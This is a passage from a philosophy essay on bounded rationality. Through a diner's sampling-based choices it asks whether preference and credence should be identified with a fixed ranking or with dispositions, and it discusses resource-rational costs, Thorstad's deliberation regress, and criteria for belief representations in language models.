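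On the structural reading, the diner's order is right if it matches her fixed ranking. On the dispositional reading, it is right if it is the one she would place after endless sampling, assuming we accept Aronowitz's tentative view that this would be better by the diner's own standards. As long as the ranking and the result of endless sampling agree, the same orders are right on both readings. The best number of samples is then also the same on both, one in the first case and seven in the second. We can therefore use efficiency to judge how the diner chooses, but not to decide which part of that process to call her preference.

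Someone who takes the dispositional reading could get a different number by denying that endless sampling would be better. But then no order would be more correct than another, and the diner would have no reason to draw a second sample. That disagreement would be about U, which we have to settle before we can calculate anything.

### Can a suitable cost justify anything?

An obvious objection to resource-rational analysis is that a theorist can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour. Suppose a right order is worth €1 to the diner and each sample costs her the same amount. Going from one sample to three raises her chance of being right by 8.4 percentage points, so the two extra samples are worth 4.2 cents each. The next two are worth about 2.6 cents each, and the two after that about 1.9 cents each. If she draws one sample, we can say that a sample costs her more than 4.2 cents. If she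 draws three, we can say that it costs between 2.6 and 4.2 cents, and if she draws five, between 1.9 and 2.6. For any odd number of samples, we can find a cost that makes it optimal. If we may also invent a separate cost for every process, anything she does is optimal, because we can suppose that every alternative would have been too much trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners also fit every diner, and their fit is just as uninformative.

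One reply is to restrict the kinds of penalty we allow. If only the number of samples is penalized, no positive penalty can justify drawing three samples and going with the minority. That strategy makes the diner right only 21.6% of the time, while a single sample would incur a smaller penalty and be right more often.

It also helps to estimate the diner's cost per sample in one situation and use it to predict her choices in another. If she draws three samples when a right order is worth €1, her cost per sample should lie between 2.6 and 4.2 cents. If a right order then becomes worth €3, and she goes on choosing optimally, she should draw seven, nine or eleven samples. Drawing five would refute the theory, or at least the assumption that her cost stayed the same. Better still, we could time the samples and find out what she would pay to save that time. People seem to draw more samples when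 the stakes are higher, which fits the theory, but many other theories also predict that people think harder about important choices.

These replies are good because they show how experiments could count against resource-rational analysis. But they leave open how to classify the burden of thinking itself. We can treat it as a limit on the diner, who would think for longer without it, or we can say that she dislikes thinking and include this dislike in her utilities. She draws the same number of samples either way. But on the second description she isn't falling short of anything, since she gets the best available combination of food and peace of mind. Few people would call slow arithmetic a matter of taste, but effort and boredom are much harder to classify.

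### Deciding how to decide

If thinking takes time and effort, it seems that a rational person should consider how much of it to do. But considering this takes time and effort too. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Her options are at first sums of money. But she could think about the question in various ways before choosing a sum, so we should add those ways of thinking to her options. She could also think about which way of thinking to use, so we should add the ways of doing that, and so on without end. Savage may have had something like this in mind when he suspected that accounting for the time and effort of thinking would lead to paradox.

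The regress makes it unclear which of these problems the saver faces, or whether the whole series has a rational solution. Each new problem is also harder than the last, so the problems look less and less like ones that a person with little time would face.

Some theorists try to solve the whole series at once. They show that after enough steps, often infinitely many, the problems converge on a final one, and they let its solution determine what is rational at the lower levels. But Philippe Mongin found in 2000, as Thorstad reports, that in one such approach a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the world is like. Such an agent would ignore her evidence. Jon Elster proposed instead that the agent should at some point stop deliberating and settle for something good enough. Thorstad replies that she must first decide what is good enough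 and in what order to look at her options, which can take as much deliberation as anything else.

His own answer is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if no other available action has higher expected utility. The same test applies to ways of deliberating, and to ways of choosing how to deliberate. The time and effort of thinking count when we judge the saver's method, but not when we judge the sum she saves. Each level is then an ordinary decision problem, which usually has its own solution. People face only the first few levels, because they can't act on considerations from higher ones. Even at those first levels they need no elaborate theory, and often they just notice that an answer feels right or wrong.

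Thorstad uses a well-known puzzle to illustrate the separate verdicts on how a person manages her thinking and on the thinking itself. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would waste a lot of effort, so a person who trusts this one may be managing her thinking sensibly. But she has still reasoned badly and reached a false conclusion, and having followed a sensible policy doesn't make her answer rational.

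This seems to be the right way to stop the regress, provided that we want a standard for judging deliberation. It gives less help to someone who wants to know how to find the best way to deliberate. There can be a best way that no one has worked out, just as there can be an undiscovered best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. People might come close to the best way of deliberating through practice or evolution.

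Separating the levels also shows how far the individuation problem extends. Suppose one sample is the best use of the diner's time, and it leads her to order noodles. On both readings, she was right to decide quickly. The readings differ only when we judge the order itself, which went against her fixed ranking on the structural reading but may not have gone against any preference on the dispositional one. Even a structural theorist might excuse the order, since Thorstad judges an action by the results that could be expected beforehand. Many of the claims that Lieder, Griffiths, Vul and others want to make are about how people should use their time, and those claims can be true on either reading.

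### Coherence within reach

Partial coherence is harder to turn into a norm. Philosophers have proposed measures of distance from coherence, but these apply only once we know which numbers are the agent's credences. A norm for limited agents could instead require coherence only where an agent can achieve it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if psychologists found that nobody can check even twelve beliefs at a time for consistency, then perhaps rationality doesn't require us to do so.

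Such a norm affects how we should assess the structural reading. On that reading, the diner's preferences satisfy IIA, which looked like a point in her favour. But she can't inspect her ranking, so she can't check or repair it. If it is coherent, she is lucky, much as someone with a strong heart is lucky. She can, however, do something about the judgments she reaches with the menu in front of her. She could notice that she favoured eggplant a minute ago and ask herself what has changed.

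This weakens the claim that the structural diner is more rational because her hidden ranking is consistent. The ranking could still be her preference, since people can have preferences they deserve no credit for.

### Conditions on a state that counts as a belief

We could also approach the problem from the other end, by asking what an inner state must be like to deserve the name "belief". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, do this for large language models, which are programs trained to predict text. Offering a language model bets won't reveal its credences, because it can't receive the winnings, but researchers can read and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

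- **Accuracy:** what researchers read off the state is mostly true, at least on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state in working out what to write.

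Accuracy isn't enough. In earlier work, the two had tested a method that identified true and false statements about common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The method had evidently picked up something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. To test whether a model uses the state that seems to mark a sentence as true, researchers can change that state to mark the sentence as false and see whether the model's answers get worse.

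These criteria constrain an agent's inner workings, which ideal decision theory doesn't do. But if we adapt them to the diner's preferences, they don't all support the same answer. Coherence and uniformity favour her fixed ranking, because it is the same on every menu. Use is less decisive, since the ranking affects her orders only through the samples, and changing it would normally change her tendencies too. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart for tastes. We would have to weigh the criteria against one another, which was also the problem with counting standards of rationality. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly because researchers can do more with a state that they can read in the same way everywhere. That gives researchers a good reason to hope the diner has such a state, but little reason to think that it is what she prefers.

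### What more sampling would lead to

Aronowitz's remarks about endless sampling suggest a simpler criterion, although she doesn't propose it as a solution. Perhaps the diner's preference is whatever she would settle on if she could sample forever.

Whether this picks out a single preference depends on how the menu affects her. In Howes and colleagues' model, a decoy makes no difference once the noise in the agent's calculations is gone. If more sampling removes the noise, the diner would settle on eggplant with either menu. But suppose the longer menu changes the samples, so that only 45% favour eggplant instead of 60%. With 101 samples, she would order eggplant 98% of the time from the short menu and noodles about 84% of the time from the long one. More thinking would lead her to opposite conclusions with the two menus, so it would be odd to say she has one stable preference.

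An experiment could help show which kind of diner she is. Pettibone gave people at most eight seconds to look at their options, and people in Farmer and colleagues' untimed experiment could stop whenever they liked. Making people keep considering the same choice for several minutes would be more informative.

Defining a diner's preference as what she would conclude after endless sampling has two weaknesses as a norm for limited agents. If noodles come to mind more easily than eggplant, endless sampling leads to noodles, and we would have to call this her preference even if she enjoys eggplant more. The definition also reintroduces an idealized agent, one with unlimited time. We could instead use the conclusion she would reach after the number of samples worth drawing. But that number depends on how long it takes to act on a choice, such as how quickly the kitchen cooks her order, and her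 preferences should not depend on that.

### What she would call a mistake

Thorstad points out that people in experiments on judgment often withdraw their answers when someone shows them the error. In his example, a traveller wants a hotel room for under $150 within five miles of a conference. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side. Thorstad uses such cases to argue against philosophers who would lower the standard of rationality until the traveller meets it. We might also use them to define preference, though Thorstad doesn't. The diner's preference would then be the one by which she would judge an order to be a mistake.

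This fits Aronowitz's description of the missing constraint quite well. It is normative because it concerns mistakes. A limited agent can apply it because she only has to judge a case put in front of her. We would show the diner her orders from both menus and ask whether she would take any of them back. If she says every time that she should have had eggplant, we have some reason to treat eggplant as her preference. If she says she simply felt like noodles that evening, we have some reason to accept that her preference changed.

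However, her answers come from the same mind as her orders, and she may produce them by sampling too. In the bat-and-ball problem, anyone can check that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20. The diner has no such check. She might regret the noodles while holding the short menu and the eggplant while holding the long one, like the version of Joe who regrets something different in every room. She may also see that two of her orders conflict without knowing which to take back.

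Both readings predict the same answers from her, so asking her can't by itself show which is correct. If we rely on her answers, we are choosing to give her second thoughts more authority than her first ones. That seems reasonable if we want to advise or criticise her, because we could then defend what we say in terms she accepts. When her second thoughts vary as much as her orders do, we should probably conclude that she has no settled preference between the dishes.

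### What evidence changes

A norm about learning could be useful for credences. The standard rule is that when someone learns something new, her credence in rain should become her earlier credence in rain on the supposition that the new information was true. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief-like state must follow any such rule. Neither they nor Aronowitz proposes using one to decide between the structural and dispositional readings, but we can see what would happen if we did.

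In the earlier example, each of the person's samples favours rain with probability 0.8, but she adjusts her answer because she has only ten samples, and says 0.75 on average. Suppose she sees the barometer fall, which is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, and the rate at which she samples rain changes as the rule requires.

| | Sampling probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
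| At first | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| After the barometer falls | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| With time for 20 samples but no new evidence | 0.80 | 0.77 |

If 0.75 were her credence, the rule would require it to rise to 0.86, but the number rises only to 0.82. The number also rises when she merely has more time. The sampling probability follows the rule and changes only when she learns something.

If we chose the sampling probability because it follows the rule, we would again be preferring whichever label makes her more rational. But we can use a weaker condition, that a credence should respond to evidence and not to how much spare time she has. Someone could meet this condition and still respond to evidence badly, so using it doesn't assume that she is rational. It also gives the natural result for anchoring, since the wheel of fortune gave people no evidence. For credences, this condition looks more promising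 than the other candidates. Its main weakness is that this person acts on what she concludes from her ten samples, not on the sampling probability.

It is less clear how to apply the condition to preferences, because evidence doesn't bear on tastes as it does on beliefs. On the structural reading, though, the Lanzhou noodles are evidence about the diner's own ranking. We could test whether she treats them as evidence by telling her that the restaurant lists them only to make the Xi'an noodles look good. If she does, she should now lean towards the Xi'an noodles less. If she leans towards the Xi'an noodles as much as before, she could still have a fixed ranking with eggplant at the top, but a structural theorist could no longer easily excuse her switch as a sensible response to new information.
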